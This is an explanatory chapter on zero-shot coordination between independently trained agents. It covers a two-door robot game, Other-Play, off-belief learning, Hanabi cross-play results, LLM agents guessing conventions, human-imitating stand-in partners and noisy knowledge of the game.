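Agents that share a code can still fail to coordinate if they act on its messages differently. Suppose two robots from different developers use the same three words in the two-door game, but when both report "nothing seen", robot 1 waits and robot 2 goes left. This mismatch occurs in an eighth of all rounds and earns −10 instead of 5, so the average falls from 9.375 to 7.5. Robots that can tell the kinds of round apart also average 7.5 without exchanging any messages.

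## What happens when agents meet partners they never trained with?

The robots from different developers in the last example at least used the same three words. Suppose instead that each robot trained beside its own partner and earned 9.375 on average. Robot 1 learned to send X for "left" and Y for "right", while robot 2 learned the reverse. Both send Z when they have read nothing, and each trusts its own sight over any message. Paired with each other, they earn:

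| Case | Share of all rounds | What happens | Average reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared round | 1/2 | Both go to the door they read | 10 | 5 |
| Private round, both read the sign | 1/8 | Both go to the door they read | 10 | 1.25 |
| Private round, one reads it | 1/4 | The other misreads the message and goes to the wrong door | −10 | −2.5 |
| Private round, neither reads it | 1/8 | Both wait | 5 | 0.625 |

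The total is 4.375. Robots without a channel earn 6.25, or 7.5 if they can tell the two kinds of round apart, and even robots that always wait earn 5.

If the meaning of Z can vary too, there are six possible codes. Two robots with randomly chosen codes earn 9.375 if the codes match, which happens one time in six. They earn 4.375 if only "left" and "right" are swapped, 6.25 if "nothing seen" is swapped with one of the directions, and 2.5 if all three meanings differ. The average over all pairings is about 5.2.

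The 9.375 is the robots' self-play score, which they earn with the partner they trained with. The 5.2 is their cross-play score, which they earn with partners from separate training runs. For two runs A and B, the cross-play score is

½ [J(π₁ᴬ, π₂ᴮ) + J(π₁ᴮ, π₂ᴬ)]

where J is the expected total reward and π₁ᴬ is the policy that run A produced for agent 1. Researchers usually average this over many pairs of runs of one algorithm. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) also describes a harder test, inter-algorithm cross-play, in which the partners come from different algorithms.

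Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) named the underlying problem zero-shot coordination in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Independent designers know which game their agents will play and may agree on a general learning method, but not on a strategy. Their agents must then cooperate at their first meeting. Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, is an easy proxy for this problem because agents that can't work with another run of their own algorithm are unlikely to work with anyone else.

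Agents that learn their own messages work badly with partners from other training runs, because nothing ties the code from one run to the code from another. The agents that Lo and colleagues trained with contrastive learning had nearly identical codes within a run, but still cooperated poorly with agents from other runs. Agents that signal through their actions have the same problem. Agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) averaged 23.97 points in two-player Hanabi with their own partners and 2.52 with partners from other runs. One agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

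Joint actions based on common knowledge are more reliable with new partners in the two-door game. Robots that can tell shared rounds from private ones have only one best plan without messages, so separately trained robots that both find it still earn 7.5 together. They risk choosing mismatched plans only when several plans are equally good.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues illustrate that problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They score 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise. Since nothing distinguishes the levers, they can only pick at random, and they score 0.1 on average. Now suppose a match on one of the levers scores 0.9 instead of 1. Agents trained in self-play avoid that lever because its reward is lower. They settle on one of the other nine and match a stranger one time in nine. If both strangers chose the 0.9 lever, they would score 0.9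 every time.

Other-Play trains agents to make that choice. It needs a list Φ of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling states, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. It then looks for the policy that maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))], averaged over all symmetries φ in Φ

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with everything relabelled. An agent that always pulls lever 3 now has a partner that may pull any of the nine equal levers, so it does better with the 0.9 lever. In practice, each agent simply sees the game through its own random relabelling in every training episode. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the five colours separately for each player.

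They added this to SAD, with and without an extra training task in which agents predict whether a card is playable. Each method produced 12 agents with four network designs:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The prediction task alone helped more than Other-Play alone, probably because it encourages agents to rely on what the hints literally reveal.

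Twenty members of a board game club also each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with an agent trained in self-play. Counting points scored before a team lost all its lives, they averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Teams lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The sample is small, but teams with the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three.

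In the two-door game, Other-Play would make the symbols X and Y useless for naming doors, because each robot would have to expect its partner to swap them. If silence is also possible, though, each robot can still send either symbol to show that it has read the sign, and stay silent if it hasn't. If the robots go to the open door only when both have read the sign, and otherwise wait, they earn 8.125.

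But they could also stay silent when they have read the sign and send something when they haven't. This rule also earns 8.125, and no relabelling of X and Y turns one rule into the other. If one robot follows the first rule and the other follows the second, they earn only 1.25. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, identified this as a general weakness of Other-Play, which gives no way to choose among several incompatible best solutions. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the result is optimal for a formal version of the problem. Since zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, they concluded that the formal version doesn't reflect its aim.

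Agents can also form conventions that don't depend on any symmetry. One Other-Play agent in Hanabi used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that shuffling the colours doesn't discourage.

### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, take a different approach and control how agents interpret one another's actions. An agent learns a policy π₁ on two assumptions: all past actions came from a fixed policy π₀, and everyone will follow π₁ from now on. It values an action a after history hᵢ as

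Q(a | hᵢ) = E[R + V(next situation)], with the hidden state drawn from the belief that π₀ implies

where V is the expected future reward if everyone follows π₁. Each action then gets a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where the temperature T is a small positive number.

At level 1, π₀ chooses actions at random. By Bayes' rule, a random action reveals nothing about what the actor has seen, so the agent learns only from an action's direct effects. If a teammate points to a card and says "red", the agent infers only that the card is red. It can still learn to give useful hints, because it assumes its partner will act sensibly on what a hint literally reveals. At level 2, the level-1 policy becomes π₀, so the agent can conclude that a teammate who avoids a promising move probably knows something against it. Each further level adds one more step of such reasoning.

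Off-belief learning has a unique result for any π₀ and T, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy. The proof requires that agents take turns. If two agents must choose the same one of two options simultaneously, off-belief learning is no different from self-play and can settle on either. Designers can get around this by treating simultaneous moves as a sequence in which no agent sees the earlier moves, but they then have to agree on the order.

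When robot 1 moves first in the two-door game, level-1 robots do as well as robots trained together. Robot 2 doesn't treat a move to the left as a clue, but if it has read nothing, it still follows, because following earns 0 on average and anything else loses 10. If robot 1 waits, robot 2's best reply is also to wait. The robots therefore earn 8.75, the same as copying earns, without any convention. However, a level-1 robot ignores messages because they have no direct effect.

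### Cat and Dog

A small game from the same paper shows what agents can do when signals have no agreed meaning. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob can't see it. Alice can:

- turn on a light that Bob can see, or leave it off, both for free;
- remove the barrier between them, which costs the team 5 but lets Bob see the animal;
- end the game for a reward of 1.

Bob then guesses the animal, which earns 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or gives up for 0.5.

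If Alice and Bob agree that "on" means cat, or that "on" means dog, they always earn 10. If they follow different conventions, they always get −10. Removing the barrier earns −5 + 10 = 5 whatever Bob believes about the light. If Alice thinks that Bob shares her convention with probability p, using the light earns 20p − 10 on average when Bob guesses, which is better than removing the barrier only if p is above 0.75. With a stranger, p is about 0.5, so removing the barrier is better.

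Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs with each method. Agents from self-play earned 10 in about half of the cross-play pairings and −10 in the others. Level-1 agents from off-belief learning removed the barrier and earned 5 with every partner. In a related method, cognitive hierarchies, agents respond to partners one level below them. At the first level, Alice ended the game immediately because she expected Bob to guess at random even after seeing the animal, so she saw no benefit in giving up reward to show it to him. Off-belief learning avoids this error by treating only past actions as random.

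In two-player Hanabi, the paper compared five runs per method, except for the older SAD agents, which had different networks. The last column gives the score with a bot trained to imitate people on an online platform:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the imitation bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
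| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Agents can score almost 21 of 25 points without any conventions. The fourth level matches Other-Play in self-play and beats it by two points in cross-play.

A much simpler method can also raise cross-play scores a great deal. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) found that ordinary policy-gradient training works well with strangers if agents get a much larger bonus than usual for keeping their choices random during training, and always take their most probable action afterwards. The bonus favours policies that treat equivalent options alike, but in some games the method doesn't find the best such policy. According to *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), existing methods score highly in Hanabi both in self-play and between separate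 training runs, but don't support settings where partners agree on conventions beforehand.

Other methods look for signals that a new partner can work out independently. For example, *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses joint attention to do this in a game where two separately trained agents must pick the same card without messages.

### Language models and "natural" conventions

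Language models start with a shared language and know a great deal about human conventions. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough for them to coordinate with unfamiliar partners, using nine small games, including Cat and Dog. The models were given the rules in plain text and told that their score would depend on play with independent partners. Some ("text agents") chose one action at a time, and others ("code agents") wrote a program for both roles.

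In one game of Cat and Dog, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that any meaning for the light was arbitrary. It used the light anyway to avoid paying 5, and chose "on" for cat as the usual choice. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called it natural that "on" meant dog. Code agents often relied on what they took to be alphabetical order. Many paired "cat" with "on" because they put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", although "off" comes first alphabetically. Others read off and on as 0 and 1 and paired "cat" with "off". In German the alphabetical rule gives the opposite result, since *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

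Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, playing as text agents with copies of themselves, failed 4% to 53% of the time in seven of the nine games, which is high for games this simple. Copies of one model could in principle share a convention, and Gemini 3 Pro's copies did. But when GPT-5.2 learned that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the barrier only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It turned on the light instead, whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to identify the animal.

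More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score in Cat and Dog fell from 3.23 points with low reasoning effort to 0.86 with high effort, because it more often wrongly assumed that it shared a convention with its partner. Claude Opus 5 removed the barrier in none of its games with low effort and in 74% with high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in 6% with low effort and 11% with high effort, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

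Hayler and colleagues then gave all agents the same short list of written principles, instructing them to avoid any signal that could be swapped for an equivalent one and any assignment of roles that could be reversed. With these principles, every pairing of four models from different companies earned exactly 5 in Cat and Dog. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games was much less reliable. The table shows how the principles affected two models playing with copies of themselves. In the second game, agents played ten rounds with the same partner, so they had time to agree on a code. In the third, a version of the small card game used to test SAD, only one convention earns the maximum of 10.

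| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, without | Grok 4.1 Fast, with | GPT-5.2, without | GPT-5.2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Ten rounds with one partner | 95.8 | 50.0 | 82.7 | 50.0 |
| Small card game | 7.38 | 8.22 | 8.92 | 7.64 |

In the ten-round game, the principles made the agents choose the safe option every time instead of building a code, which roughly halved their reward. The principles also helped code agents little outside Cat and Dog and one other game. Hayler and colleagues prefer too much caution to relying on imagined conventions. That is right when agents meet once, but not obviously when they work together for long.

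The models' knowledge of labels sometimes helped them coordinate. In a symmetrical version of the card game, two opposite conventions both earn 10, while the safe option, which agents that learn without labels have to take, earns 8. Code agents from different models earned 9.53 on average because nearly all of them matched the letters A and C to the cards 1 and 2 in order. But labels can also draw a model away from the best reward. When one lever paid slightly more than the others and a big red arrow pointed to another, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, whereas Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the one that paid more.

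All of this concerns messages and signals whose meaning the agents have to guess. It does not settle the question for models that write programs, since *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* argues the opposite in its title.

### The conventions people use

An agent that avoids conventions will miss those that its human partners expect it to know. Fukushima and colleagues also measured the convention gap for agents trained with off-belief learning. This gap is how much less often played cards fail than the literal meaning of the hints would predict. It rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, as intended, compared with 26.2 for people. The average chance of failure predicted from the literal hints rose from 7.8% to 24.1%, yet the higher-level agents' cards failed less often than those of level 1.

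Fukushima and Puphal (2026) broke these gaps down by situation in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*. Where people and agents use the same conventions, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. The main difference was in hints that point to one card but mean that the player should play another. After a colour hint of this kind, the gap was 61 points for people and 14 for level 5. People also made such plays about nine times as often, though these were still under 3% of all people's plays. A second collection of games from the same platform showed the same pattern.

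A large gap doesn't mean a player is strong. Level 5 averaged 24.16 points, and the people in the first collection averaged 18.52. A large gap doesn't prove that partners share a convention either, because the gap is also positive if one player simply tends to hint at playable cards.

Fukushima and Puphal also blocked level-5 agents from playing cards in the situations with the largest gaps. Blocking play in one situation lowered the score only slightly, because the agents partly conveyed the same meaning in other ways. Blocking play in several situations together lowered it by 1.84 points, more than twice the sum of the separate losses (0.77). Removing a single convention from a trained policy is a poor measure of how much the policy depends on conventions as a whole.

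### Human-like partners

Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduces stand-ins for human Hanabi players. The researchers trained networks to imitate people in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games. The two-player imitators still scored zero in 11–18% of games, mostly because they met situations that the recordings didn't cover. Further training with IPPO improved their play, while a penalty kept their choices close to the original imitators'. The finished two-player stand-ins scored zero in at most 0.1% of games.

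Entrants may train on 3,079 published games, and each agent then plays 1,000 games with the stand-ins through a server that keeps their networks secret. This is ad hoc teamwork rather than zero-shot coordination, because the partners come from a different training method. These are some of the two-player results:

| Agent | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins with each other | 22.76 | 23 |
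| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitator trained on the published games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| IPPO in self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with a description of human conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |

Off-belief learning ranked first without using any human data. Other-Play scored well below it, although its agents cooperate well with one another, so a high cross-play score within one algorithm doesn't guarantee success with other partners. DeepSeek-R1, a general language model not trained for Hanabi, played only 100 games. Telling it the conventions nearly doubled its average score, but its median score stayed at zero.

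The stand-ins for human players are modelled on a single community, whose members learn a published set of conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested whether people play with these stand-ins as they do with other people.

### When the rules of the game aren't common knowledge

Zero-shot coordination still assumes that all designers know exactly the same game, but real designers measure the world separately. Suppose the robots can tell private rounds from shared ones, and each reads the sign in a private round with probability s. Waiting is best in private rounds until s reaches about 0.71. Robot 1's designers measure s as 0.70 and train it to wait, while robot 2's designers measure it as 0.72 and train theirs to go. The robots then lose 10 in every private round, and their overall average falls from about 7.5 to 0.

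This kind of failure does the most harm when agents choose joint actions from common knowledge, because agents that run the same planner on different models of the game can get different plans. It can also mislead an agent that infers what its partner knows from the partner's actions. Agents with a shared message code could compare their measurements before acting.

*Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem as one of hidden information. The true game E comes from a known distribution, and each agent i sees only its own imperfect copy Eᵢ, drawn with probability P(Eᵢ | E). Making E part of the hidden state and Eᵢ part of agent i's private observations gives an ordinary Dec-POMDP, larger than the original, whose rules are common knowledge again. Existing methods such as Other-Play therefore apply to it. In the example, robots that both know their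 measurements may be slightly wrong could always wait in private rounds. If s is at most 0.75, they lose no more than about 0.6 per private round (10 × 0.75² − 5) by doing so.

Anwar and colleagues tested this on a game with three levers whose rewards vary from game to game. Each agent sees the rewards with random errors, and the team loses 2 if the agents pull different levers. In a longer version, the agents play 16 rounds and see each other's previous choice. Agents trained in self-play did well with the partners they trained with but generally poorly with others. Agents trained on noisy copies of the game cooperated well with new partners whose errors were as large as their own. When one agent saw the rewards more accurately than the other, they did only as well as if both had the less accurate view.

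Training with varying amounts of error fixed this in the longer game. When one agent saw the rewards exactly and its partner saw them with very large errors (a standard deviation of 5), the pair did about as well as two agents that both saw them exactly, because the partner could learn from the first agent's choices. The extra training made little difference in the one-round version, where there were no earlier choices to learn from. It also helped little when only one of the two agents had it.
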